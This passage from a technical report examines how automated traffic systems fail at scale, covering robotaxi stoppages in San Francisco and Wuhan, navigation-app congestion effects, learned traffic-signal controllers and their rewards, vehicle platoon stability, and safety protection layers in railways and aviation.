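The solution is W ≈ 5.3 minutes. Cars in the blackout area then send about 78 requests a minute and wait that long for each one, so about 410 of them are stopped at any moment. Cars elsewhere send 62 requests a minute, so about 330 of them are stopped too. Those 330 are on streets with working traffic lights, perhaps in Phoenix or Los Angeles, and they stop only because they share assistants with San Francisco.

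The real overload was evidently milder or briefer than the one in the model. At the model's rate of 78 long stops a minute, cars in the blackout area would pass Waymo's total of 1,593 in about 20 minutes, but Waymo's fleet took up to eleven hours to reach it. The model is therefore more useful for comparing remedies than for estimating what happened that evening.

| Change to the model | Wait in blackout area (minutes) | Cars held in blackout area | Cars held elsewhere |
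|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.3 | 410 | 330 |
| Cars elsewhere go first | 6.8 | 460 | 40 |
| Cars in blackout area go first | 0.7 | 100 | eventually all 2,200 |
| 20 more assistants | 2.2 | 240 | 150 |
| One request per 10 minutes in blackout area | 1.4 | 100 | 100 |

Giving priority to the blackout area has the worst result. The 800 cars there can occupy every assistant, and the other 2,200 stop one after another as they need answers. Serving cars elsewhere first reduces the total from about 740 to 500, because each reply to them allows another 30 minutes of driving, compared with only five in the blackout area. But it also lengthens the wait in the blackout area, where emergency crews are busiest.

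A rule based on each car's position might do better, for instance by answering a car in an ambulance's path before one at the kerb. It would reduce the harm that waiting cars cause, though it would not add capacity. According to SFCTA, Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors (the city's legislators) in March 2026 that it had created a triage system for operational problems.

Reserve staff add capacity, but they need to start quickly. Bringing the average wait back to 30 seconds would take 109 assistants, 39 more than the model starts with, and a real service would need some to spare because requests arrive unevenly. At the same hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain described systems that can increase the supply of remote assistance, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). With the backlog growing by 80 cars a minute, reserves who take half an hour to log in would be too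 late to prevent most of the damage. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to ensure that operators have backup remote operations for such failures, according to the Cyprus Mail.

Reducing the number of requests is the most effective change in the table, and it needs no extra staff. If each car in the blackout area sent one request every 12 minutes, total demand would be about 136 a minute, just within capacity. Waymo's main repair takes this approach by letting the company mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests about dead signals. Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests. But with fewer requests, cars cross more dark junctions without a human check, so the repair's safety depends on the cars' own judgement. The mark is also a new shared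 input, and if someone applied it to the wrong district, every car there could become less cautious at once.

Staffing also has to grow with the fleet. With 6,000 cars, the same 70 assistants in the model are overloaded on an ordinary day. Cummings and Koopman both want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. Waymo's service area is still growing, and in August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved its expansion into more of the state.

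### Wuhan

At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that driverless cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. Police said a preliminary investigation pointed to a "system malfunction" that had stopped more than 100 robotaxis, and that nobody was injured, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. They did not explain what had malfunctioned, and no fuller official finding appears to have followed.

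Passengers described two different messages. One saw a notice on the car's screen that reported a driving system malfunction and promised staff in five minutes, but nobody came. Another, Lu Guanggu, had been stopped on an elevated ring road for about half an hour when he heard an automated message attributing the problem to a "network issue". Wang (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that his 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. In the same article, Zhu Xichan of Tongji University judged it more likely that the cars had lost communication with Baidu's central computers than that their driving software had failed.

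A Chinese press account published a hundred days later, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the stoppage began when the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy that made them halt where they were. It cites no evidence for this cause. It also reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped and that there were several rear-end collisions.

Lost contact is a plausible cause. So many cars stopping on one evening suggests a shared trigger, and Lu's car left the main carriageway after the SOS system responded, so it could apparently still drive. But a cloud service that crashed or sent a bad command over a working link could have had the same effects. It is also unclear why only about 100 cars stopped. Baidu had hundreds of robotaxis in Wuhan, and a complete failure of a shared cloud service might have stopped more of them. The others may have been parked that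 evening, or only part of the service may have failed.

If the press account is right, the cars in Wuhan stopped on roads they could have handled. Vehicles that use mobile networks routinely lose contact for short periods, so designers must decide how long a car may continue without contact and where it should stop. If every car halts ten seconds after the last message from a server, one server failure stops the whole fleet within ten seconds, wherever the cars are. If each car instead drives to the next exit or lay-by, the same failure ends the service but leaves far fewer cars in traffic lanes. A draft Chinese standard would require cars' onboard systems to handle lost contact. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan was still suspended in July, according to 凤凰网.

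### Gridlock on the Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. This time the crowd was expected, and organisers had arranged a geofence to manage traffic, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Waymo cars still struggled with the traffic and pedestrians before the show began. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lurie wrote that, by the end, automated vehicles were stopped in travel lanes and city shuttle buses were stuck in the gridlock. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours.

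A disabled Waymo at Lake and Arguello streets held up a line of robotaxis, which did not drive around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers behind them slowly realised the line was not moving and overtook the cars one by one.

Waiting behind a stopped vehicle is usually right in a traffic jam, because the vehicle ahead will soon move. If that vehicle cannot move, every car behind it with the same software makes the same mistake. Cars can also block each other in a circle, such as on a full roundabout where each car is waiting for the one in front. Some Waymo cars got stuck in a roundabout that night, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, though the cause is not clear. Smith had noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures of the December blackout. He pointed out that clearing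 such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator's system treats each car as independent.

Waymo confirmed that some cars also ran out of charge but did not say how many, according to SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026). A stationary electric car still powers its sensors, computers and air conditioning. If these draw 3 kilowatts, an assumed figure, a car with 12 kilowatt-hours left goes flat after four hours without moving. Normally it would drive to a depot well before then, but the jam blocked the way. Tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours. Cars that went flat in the jam therefore made it worse, because nobody could remove them quickly.

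Many people in the area reported losing mobile service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Koopman told the station that a car without communications cannot get help, and that even with a working connection, a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once. Lost contact or a shortage of assistants could have contributed to the gridlock, but there is no public confirmation that either stopped any particular car that night.

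Waymo blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures. Underscore SF, citing the news site SFGate, reported that the city had announced many of the closures weeks earlier. Both could be true if police closed more streets that evening. Uber blamed Waymo for blocking key roads and reported that 66% of its own drivers in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge, were moving at 10 mph or less at 9 pm. That figure is evidence of heavy traffic but not of who caused it, and Uber competes with Waymo. Even Rafael Mandelman, a city supervisor who wants the state to consider banning Waymo's cars from the streets during major events, described them as only one of several causes.

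### Does waiting in a traffic lane count as safe?

Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane for help arguably belongs at Level 3. A system that keeps moving safely while it waits for help would still qualify as Level 4. His argument is part of a four-year effort to add a minimum standard to the definition of a minimal risk condition, which a stop would have to meet to count as one. He considers the December jams a clear example of why the definition needs such a standard.

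A definition of "minimal risk condition" that accepts almost any halt includes a car that stops at a junction and cannot leave until a person answers its query. That car depends on the person, even if the person never touches the controls. Calling the stop a minimal risk condition hides this dependence from regulators and from the city whose street the car blocks.

In its filing, Waymo does not address the classification but defends the waiting. It designed its cars to wait when uncertain so that they do not enter a junction wrongly, and it says replies usually come promptly. Nearly all the long stops in December ended with the car driving on. Waymo also disputes what the count of stops means, because only a manual review could confirm that each car needed outside help. Human drivers also hesitate at dark junctions, and an operator could add that a car pausing for an answer has not ended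 its trip, so the rules for a final stop do not apply to it.

This defence works for a short pause, because waiting half a minute at a dark junction does little harm compared with driving into crossing traffic. But in the queue model the wait grows from half a minute to more than five minutes, even though each car behaves the same way. Whether the pause is acceptable therefore depends on how many other cars are requesting help, which a single car cannot observe.

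A time limit would remove some of that dependence. For example, after a minute without a reply, a car could turn off the road or pull over on its own. Many of Waymo's cars could probably have done this in December, because the company eventually directed the fleet to pull over and park. A time limit would have helped less on 4 July, when there was little room to move. Several hundred cars looking for kerb space in one district also might not all find it.

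Smith's argument is strongest for fast roads. Some passengers in Wuhan were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. If those cars could still drive and stopped only because they had lost contact, they could have pulled over to the roadside instead, which would have been safer for their passengers.

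## How can optimising routes and signals make traffic worse?

The San Francisco blackout began with a fire and the Wuhan stoppage with a malfunction, but traffic can also get worse when every component works as designed. This happens because each component improves only the part of the traffic it measures. A navigation app, for example, finds the fastest route for one driver and ignores the delay that driver causes everyone else.

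### Braess's paradox

In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every trip through a network slower. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through point A or through point B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes (drivers/100) minutes, so it slows down as it fills. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers divide evenly, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

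Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes almost no time. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, the narrow road from Start to A takes only 40 minutes, so it is always faster than the 45-minute road to B. The same comparison holds for the second half of the trip. Every driver therefore goes from Start to A to B to End, and the trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to one of the old routes would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch back.

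Closing a road can reduce congestion. When New York closed 42nd Street for a day in 1990, congestion in the area fell, though this may have been because some drivers stayed away.

A navigation app can do the same harm as a new link if it directs drivers to a back street few of them knew. In the table, some of the 4,000 drivers have an app that shows the link, and the rest still split evenly between the old routes.

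| Drivers with the app | Their trip (minutes) | Other drivers' trip (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65 | 65 |
| 12.5% | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 25% | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 50% | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| All | 80 | – | 80 |

App users always have faster trips than other drivers, so each driver has a good reason to install the app. The average trip is fastest when 12.5% of drivers use it, but the saving is only about 20 seconds. When more than 25% use it, the average trip is slower than it was without the link.

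### Navigation apps at different levels of use

Simulations of real cities have found similar thresholds. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. They raised the share of drivers who follow a service from zero to 100% in ten-point steps and ran each case ten times. When everyone followed a service, the number of road segments used by at least one car fell by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome.

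The effect on carbon dioxide emissions, which reflect congestion as well as distance, differed between cities. In heavy traffic in Milan, full adoption of Google Maps or TomTom cut emissions by 19–22%. In Rome, emissions were lowest with Google Maps at 40% adoption. At higher adoption, emissions there exceeded those with no app by 2.2% for Google Maps and 9.1% for Bing Maps. The researchers attribute the difference between the cities to the services moving Rome's traffic onto major roads that were already busy, while the equivalent roads in Milan had room to spare. TomTom's eco-routing, which balances each driver's travel time against fuel use, followed much the same pattern.

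The simulation used routes for typical traffic, not live conditions, so it does not test how apps respond to a sudden closure. It also compares app users with simulated drivers who roughly know the fastest route, so the result depends on how well real drivers choose routes without help.

Route recommendations can also cause queues when the fastest route has little capacity. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models two routes that together have enough capacity for everyone. If many drivers follow an app, more cars can try to enter the fast route than it can admit, and a queue builds up at the entrance. Suppose the fast route admits 1,000 cars an hour and the slow one 3,000, and 3,000 cars an hour arrive. If half of them want the fast route, 500 an hour join a growing queue while the slow route runs at half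 its capacity. The travel times that drivers compare in the model do not include the wait to enter. Simulations in Aimsun, a more detailed traffic simulator, supported the effect.

### Why drivers swing between two roads

Delayed information can create queues even when roads have spare capacity. Suppose 60 cars a minute reach a fork, and each of the two roads beyond it lets 40 cars a minute through. Every driver follows an app that uses queue lengths from five minutes ago. If the app first sends all the cars to road A, the queue there grows by 20 cars a minute and reaches 100 before the app shows it. The app then sends new arrivals to road B, where the queue becomes longer than A's within two minutes, but drivers keep joining it for another five minutes before the app shows the change. This switching continues, and the peak queue on each road settles at 150 cars, a wait of nearly four minutes.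 With a ten-minute delay, the peak would be 300 cars.

In this example, a road lets through 40 cars a minute however long its queue is. Real roads carry less traffic when overcrowded, and *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) included this effect in a model of two identical roads. The swings died out when delays were short, but above a critical delay they grew until more cars were entering one road than leaving it. Nearly every new driver then chose the other road, which jammed as well. Simulated cars on a five-by-five grid of streets produced similar growing swings.

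Faster data would help only up to a point, because information also becomes outdated during the trip. A driver who chooses a route at the start may reach its busiest section twenty minutes later.

Traffic can swing back and forth between two roads even if the routing app shows current travel times. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, modelled drivers who shift gradually towards the faster of two congested highways. When the two travel times become equal, most drivers are still choosing the highway that used to be faster, so it keeps filling and becomes the slower one. The swings fade when traffic is free-flowing.

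Bianchin and Pasqualetti found their model consistent with sensor data from two parallel freeways in Southern California, SR60-W and I10-W, on a Friday in March 2020. This is weak evidence that apps cause such swings in practice, because the data cover one day and road sensors do not record why a driver chose a road.

### Closures and wildfires

Navigation apps can also lead drivers into danger when they optimise only for travel time. In December 2017, the Skirball Fire shut the 405 freeway in Los Angeles. Officials said that apps routed some drivers around the closure into burning neighbourhoods under evacuation orders (LAist, 2017). Evacuated streets have little traffic, so an app that ranks routes by travel time may well send drivers through them.

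City councilman Paul Koretz introduced a motion stating that apps had also caused congestion where officials were ordering streets closed, according to Orange County Coast's *Waze, Google Maps make traffic matters worse during Skirball and Creek fires*. Waze had marked about 150 road segments as closed, but Carrier Management (2017) reported a spokeswoman's comment that the fires were moving so fast that the company had trouble keeping up. These accounts come from officials, drivers and the company, and do not measure how much traffic the apps diverted.

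Apps may also matter less in evacuations than these reports suggest. Washington State University's *Researchers work to improve wildfire evacuation planning* describes a survey with more than 700 responses from residents of California, Oregon and Colorado. It found that many people do not necessarily use GPS navigation when they evacuate. Heavy traffic alone can block the way out. *Simulation Pipeline for Traffic Evacuation in Urban Areas* (2020) describes how heavy outbound traffic quickly jammed intersections in Paradise, California, during the November 2018 wildfire, trapping hundreds of residents.

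Waze now routes drivers around official evacuation zones by default, if it has received the boundaries in advance. A driver can still select a faster route through the zone unless someone has marked its roads as closed.

Rerouting also changes the traffic that signal engineers plan for. According to *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022), navigation apps act as traffic managers, but authorities do not account for the apps' rerouting in their own control decisions. This could create a feedback loop. If adaptive lights give more green time to diverted cars, their new route becomes faster and the app sends more cars along it.

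### How adaptive traffic lights work

Fixed-time lights follow a timetable regardless of traffic. Actuated lights use detectors and simple rules to extend a green while cars keep arriving or end it early when no more arrive. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes actuated control as the prevailing practice on real streets.

Adaptive systems recalculate signal timings from estimates of current or approaching traffic. SCOOT changes timings by a few seconds at a time, which limits the effect of one bad measurement. Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has a computer at each junction that groups approaching cars into clusters and schedules a green light for each cluster. The computer sends the expected departures to neighbouring junctions and revises its schedule every few seconds.

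Reinforcement learning replaces the engineers' timing rules with learned ones. A program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its parameters to earn a higher reward. For a traffic light, the input might be the length of the queue in each lane, the action is which direction gets green next, and the reward might subtract a point for every second a car waits. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such a controller, once trained, needs less computing power in real time than adaptive systems that solve a mathematical optimisation problem.

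Learned signal controllers remain mostly in simulators, apart from additions such as SCOOT's AI predictions. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) describes them as largely undeployed in real cities. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) still tests a single simulated junction and leaves interactions with neighbouring junctions to future work.

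### Learned controllers when a lane is blocked

Nguyen and colleagues built a simulator called T-REX that blocks lanes at random places and times. Simulated drivers slow down near the blockage, change lanes and sometimes take another route. The researchers tested four learned methods on an artificial four-by-four grid and on street networks from the German cities of Cologne and Ingolstadt.

On the grid, incidents raised the average travel time from 146 to 192 seconds (32%) under IDQN, a method in which each junction learns separately, and from 145 to 161 seconds (11%) under Greedy, a simple rule-based controller. In another experiment, the researchers trained IDQN on normal traffic before introducing incidents, and its travel time rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400. On one network, an ordinary fixed-time plan did best under incidents, at 117 seconds, compared with 158 for Greedy and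 179 for MPLight, a learned method that balances queues upstream and downstream.

In nearly all normal traffic, a queue moves when its light turns green, but a blocked lane can prevent this. A controller that responds to long queues may then keep giving the stuck queue green time that other directions could use.

One learned controller, FMA2C, did better than Greedy in the largest Ingolstadt network, settling at about 303 seconds after further training with incidents, compared with 334 for Greedy. FMA2C adds a layer of managing programs above the junctions. But it learned slowly and performed poorly on some of the smaller networks.

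Training with incidents did not reliably help either. Controllers trained on normal traffic often coped better with new incidents than those trained on incidents, perhaps because the latter had adapted too closely to the particular blockages in their training. *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control* (2023), however, cites earlier studies on small networks in which training with failed sensors made learned control quite robust to sensor failures and surges in demand.

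These findings are compatible because a failed sensor removes part of the input and a surge adds cars, but an incident also changes where drivers go and how they drive. Engineers can imitate a failed sensor in training by deleting its readings, which is much easier than simulating how thousands of drivers respond to a crash. T-REX relies on assumptions about how drivers find out about an incident, so its travel times may not hold on real streets.

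Nguyen and colleagues conclude that current learned methods are not ready for reliable deployment. Comparisons in other research may also be too favourable to these methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* points out that many studies train and test on nearly the same traffic, and often compare the results with fixed-time lights when most real lights are actuated. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) tests more widely by mapping a controller's capacity region, the range of traffic demands it can serve without queues growing indefinitely.

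### What the reward leaves out

A controller can earn the highest possible reward and still serve some people badly. At one junction, a main road might carry 60 cars a minute and a side street only one car every two minutes. To serve the side street, the controller must stop the main road for 20 seconds, and 20 cars queue up. If the main road can clear 120 cars a minute, the queue takes another 20 seconds to disappear, and the interruption adds 20 × 40 ÷ 2 = 400 car-seconds of delay.

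If the controller serves the side street every T minutes, the cars there wait T/2 minutes on average. Their delay adds up to 15T car-seconds per minute, and the main road's delay adds up to 400/T. The total is smallest when T is about 5.2 minutes. A controller that minimises total delay therefore makes some drivers on the side street wait more than five minutes at a red light, because one person's five-minute wait adds as much to the total as 30 people's ten-second waits.

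If a signal controller's reward counts only vehicle delay, its best policy is never to let pedestrians cross, because each crossing phase adds 400 car-seconds of delay and pedestrians' waiting is not counted. A conventional optimiser with the same goal would have the same problem.

A maximum waiting time prevents this and adds little delay. Serving the side street every two minutes raises the main road's delay from about 78 to 200 car-seconds per minute, or roughly two seconds per car. Designers can impose the limit outside the learned controller, so that it holds regardless of what the controller has learned. Giving pedestrians some weight in the reward would also help, but it would not guarantee that any particular person gets to cross.

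### Lines of connected vehicles

Optimised driving can also create waves of braking within a lane. One car brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and traffic further back stops. A line of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next.

The gain g is the size of a car's change in speed divided by that of the car in front. If every car has the same gain, a slowdown is gⁿ times its original size after n cars. With a gain of 1.1, a slowdown of 5 km/h grows to 13 km/h after ten cars. After 25 cars it is about 10.8 times its original size, enough to stop traffic moving at 50 km/h. With a gain of 0.9, only about a third of the original slowdown remains after ten cars. The gain can differ between gentle and abrupt changes of speed, so a designer has to keep it at or below 1 for all of them.

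Ordinary adaptive cruise control uses sensors such as radar to measure the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. Connected vehicles also transmit their acceleration by radio, so the following car can brake at almost the same moment. This helps keep the gain below 1 even when the cars drive close together. If the radio link fails, the following car needs a longer gap because it responds later, which can push the gain above 1 and leaves less room to stop.

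Opening that gap can start a wave. Suppose a leader and ten followers are travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres a second), with gaps of 0.6 seconds (18 metres), when they all lose the link. If the safe gap without radio is 1.5 seconds (45 metres), the first follower must drop back 27 metres relative to the leader, and the tenth must drop back 270 metres. To do so in 30 seconds, the tenth follower must average 32 km/h less than the leader. Over two minutes, the difference is only 8 km/h, but the cars remain too close for longer.

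Automated vehicles can also damp the stop-and-go waves that human drivers create. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes three experiments in which one automated car drove among human drivers. The standard deviation of speed fell by between 49.5% and 80.8%. The number of cars passing per hour rose by 14.1% and 9.8% in two experiments but fell by 2.5% in the third.

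*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a ring-road experiment in which a traffic wave formed under human driving, disappeared when researchers switched on the automated control, and returned when they switched it off. This is good evidence that the control caused the change. But drivers on a ring follow one another and cannot leave, while drivers on a freeway can overtake.

A trial on Interstate 24 near Nashville, part of a 100-vehicle experiment called the MegaVanderTest, tested the idea in ordinary traffic. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single automated vehicle in one of the four lanes reduced both speed oscillations and differences in speed between vehicles. The researchers could measure this because 276 cameras on 40 poles tracked all the traffic along 4.2 miles of freeway (*Emission reduction potential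 of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, 2026). On an open road, researchers cannot repeat the same wave without the automated car, so it is harder to rule out that the wave would have weakened anyway.

### The case for optimisation

Apart from the road trials, most estimates of the gains come from simulation. Cornacchia and colleagues report that Google's routing reduced travel time by 6.5% and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7% in the company's simulation of Salt Lake City. Routes chosen for everyone's benefit could achieve more. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites a study in which such routes cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30%, although this saved each traveller only one to three minutes.

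Designers can keep much of the benefit of navigation apps while making drivers react less uniformly. In the example of the fork, if only half of the drivers follow the app and the rest divide evenly, the peak queue falls from 150 cars to 30. If only a third follow it, no queue forms. Krall and colleagues found a similar benefit in their grid when information was old, but when it was fresh, the network carried the most traffic if every driver had it.

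Averaging travel times over a longer period also reduces the swings, but it makes the information older. In the model by Krall and colleagues, averaging reduced the network's capacity when the information was delayed only briefly and nearly always increased it when the delay was long. App designers therefore need to know how old their data is before they choose a remedy. Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose limiting how quickly drivers respond to congestion, for example by controlling how often apps update their suggestions. None of these methods should hide a road closure from anyone. In an evacuation, an app could tell every driver about the closure and still suggest different routes around it to different drivers.

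Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2024 traffic-light design by Jiang and colleagues that switches from a learned controller to a regular cycle when sensor data deteriorates. This gives up some efficiency but ensures each direction still gets a turn. The design might not detect a blocked lane, because the sensors there may be working properly.

Coordinated routing is harder to introduce because drivers can ignore an app. A robotaxi operator could impose it on its own cars. But under the best overall division of traffic in Braess's network, 500 people travel for 45 minutes and the other 3,500 travel for 67.5 minutes, which is longer than their trips took before the link opened. An operator competing for passengers has little reason to send its own on the slower routes.

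## How do railways, air traffic control and traffic lights contain control errors?

A badly designed optimiser can leave a driver at a red light for five minutes, but a separate device in the roadside cabinet prevents it from giving both streets a green light for more than a moment. Similarly, in railways and aviation, an optimiser or a person proposes an action, such as the order of trains through a junction, and a protection layer blocks it if it would be dangerous.

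The protection layer can be much simpler than the optimiser because it only has to reject bad actions, which is easier than finding good ones. A junction with eight groups of signals has 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs of groups, so an engineer can check them all and mark the ones that must never be green together. An optimiser at the same junction might respond to queues of 0 to 30 cars on eight approaches, which gives 31⁸, or about 850 billion, possible inputs, far too many to check one by one.

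Engineers can also change the optimiser without repeating all the safety work, as long as the protection layer does not rely on the optimiser's data or code. However, the layer protects only against the conditions its designers built it to check for.

### Railway interlocking and train protection

On a modern railway, a signaller or a traffic management system requests a route for each train. The interlocking grants the request only if the points (the movable rails) are locked in the right position and no other train has a conflicting route. Otherwise it refuses the request and the train waits.

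An interlocking cannot stop a driver from passing a red signal, but automatic train protection can. Its onboard computer compares the train's speed with the permitted speed and applies the brakes if the driver does not slow down in time. Where a lower limit lies ahead, it must act before the train gets there. A train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs (22.2² − 8.3²) ÷ (2 × 0.7), or about 300 metres, to slow from 80 km/h to 30 km/h.

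The safe state in both cases is a stopped train. Neither layer detects a fallen tree or a car stuck on a level crossing, and neither prevents delay. On a single-track line, bad planning could fill every passing place with trains that need to go in opposite directions. The interlocking would prevent a collision, but no train could move until one backed out. Both layers also depend on correct data. If a speed limit is missing from the data, train protection will let trains exceed it.

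### Conflict monitors in traffic signals

A conflict monitor in the roadside cabinet measures the voltage on the wires that feed the lamps, so it can detect conflicting greens whether they come from a software error or a short circuit. If two conflicting greens stay on together for about half a second, the monitor overrides the signal controller and switches the junction to flashing red. Drivers then treat the junction as an all-way stop, usually until a technician resets the equipment.

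An engineer programs the list of permitted combinations into the monitor. If the engineer marks a dangerous pair as permitted, the monitor will not react to it. The monitor also does not measure queues or waiting times, so a learned controller that never gave a side street a green light could pass this check indefinitely.

Flashing red lets fewer cars through a busy junction than normal signals do, so a monitor that triggers it too easily causes congestion. It also needs electricity, and many signals were dark during the San Francisco blackout.

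### Collision avoidance in the air

If air traffic controllers fail to keep two aircraft apart, an onboard collision-avoidance system instructs the pilots to climb or descend. Because an aircraft cannot stop, the safe state is enough vertical distance between the two as they pass. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a family of such systems, to succeed the current one, TCAS II.

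ACAS X gives advice that was optimised long before any flight. Engineers build a statistical model of how two aircraft move during an encounter, and assign a penalty to a collision and a much smaller one to an alert. A computer then finds the action with the lowest expected penalty for each combination of height difference, climb rates and time to closest approach, and stores the results in a table. During a flight, the system estimates the current situation about once a second and looks up the advice in the table.

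The calculation works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 units for a collision and 10 for an alert. Suppose also that, 15 seconds before that moment, two converging aircraft have a 1% chance of colliding if the system stays silent and a 0.02% chance if it alerts. The expected penalty is 100 for staying silent and 10 + 2 = 12 for alerting, so the table entry is "alert".

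Alerting five seconds earlier would reduce the chance of collision to 0.01%, for an expected cost of 11. But in nine out of ten such encounters, the aircraft move apart by themselves within five seconds. Waiting has an expected cost of only 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, because the system can still alert later, so the table entry is "wait".

Since the table does not change in flight, researchers can analyse it on the ground. In 2015, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used theorem-proving software to find conditions under which an instruction is certain to keep two aircraft apart. They checked the advice from the then-current version of ACAS X against these conditions and found cases where it did not meet them. These cases would not necessarily end in a collision, because the system can strengthen or reverse its advice a moment later. The proof also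 depends on assumptions about how quickly and strongly the pilots respond.

Pilots do not always follow the advice. In 2002, two aircraft with the older TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb. ACAS X cannot avoid an aircraft it does not detect, and it does not prevent crashes into the ground.

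Researchers have also trained neural networks to approximate a drone version of the table, because the networks need far less memory. A proof about the table does not automatically hold for a network that approximates it.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers use safety integrity levels (SILs) to specify how dependable a protection function must be, from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, gives the SIL 4 target for European train control equipment as one dangerous random failure per billion hours. That is about one in 114,000 years of continuous operation, or one in 114 years across 1,000 units. Each level down allows roughly ten times as many failures.

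This target makes sense for a component that wears out, but a software error is a design error, which causes harm whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. Nobody can test every combination of inputs to a complex program, so the railway standards prescribe how to develop the software. Engineers write down the safety requirements, derive the design and code from them in stages, check each stage against the one before, and test the program against the requirements. For software, a SIL mostly describes how rigorous this process was, rather than a measured failure rate. The process can still miss a requirement that nobody wrote down.

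### Lost speed limits on the Cambrian line

On 20 October 2017, trains in Wales ran without speed restrictions, although the signalling centre's display showed the restrictions as active. The fault was in conventional software that used no machine learning.

The Cambrian lines use in-cab signalling. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to move and its speed limits. Temporary speed restrictions come from a separate server, where signallers enter them. Seven were in force at the time, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. If someone at a crossing can see 200 metres along the track, they have 24 seconds of warning when a train is travelling at 30 km/h, but only nine at 80 km/h.

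Just after 11 pm on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself. It did this 10 to 12 times a year, as a safe response to situations its programmers had not foreseen. The restart erased the temporary speed restrictions from its memory, and the server failed to send them again. According to RAIB, three trains crossed the affected line the next morning before anyone noticed. At about 10:02 am, a fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt, and the driver reported a fault with the information on his screen.

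The designers had expected signallers to catch such an error. The radio block centre met SIL 4, but the server met only SIL 2. To compensate, signallers had to compare the restrictions on their display with a printed list before they allowed trains to move again. However, one part of the server's program both sent the restrictions to the radio block centre and updated the display. When that part failed, the display kept the data from before the restart and showed every restriction as active. The same failure also left the button for resuming service enabled, when the program should have disabled it.

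A calculation with assumed figures shows how much this shared part mattered. Suppose the server fails to send the restrictions once in 1,000 restarts, and a signaller overlooks their absence once in 100 checks. If the display works independently, the loss goes unnoticed once in 100,000 restarts, or about once in 9,000 years at 11 restarts a year. If the display fails together with the server, even a perfect signaller cannot detect the loss, so it goes unnoticed once in 1,000 restarts, or about once in 91 years.

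The failure left some traces. An error message appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. On the signallers' display, the markers for the restrictions reappeared all at once instead of one by one as usual. Nobody had told the signallers to watch for this.

RAIB concluded that the designers could have prevented the loss by either sending the radio block centre's data to the display by a separate path or monitoring the part of the program that failed. A simple check on the age of the data would probably have helped too. The radio block centre was meant to report its restrictions repeatedly, so the display could have turned every marker red when the reports stopped.

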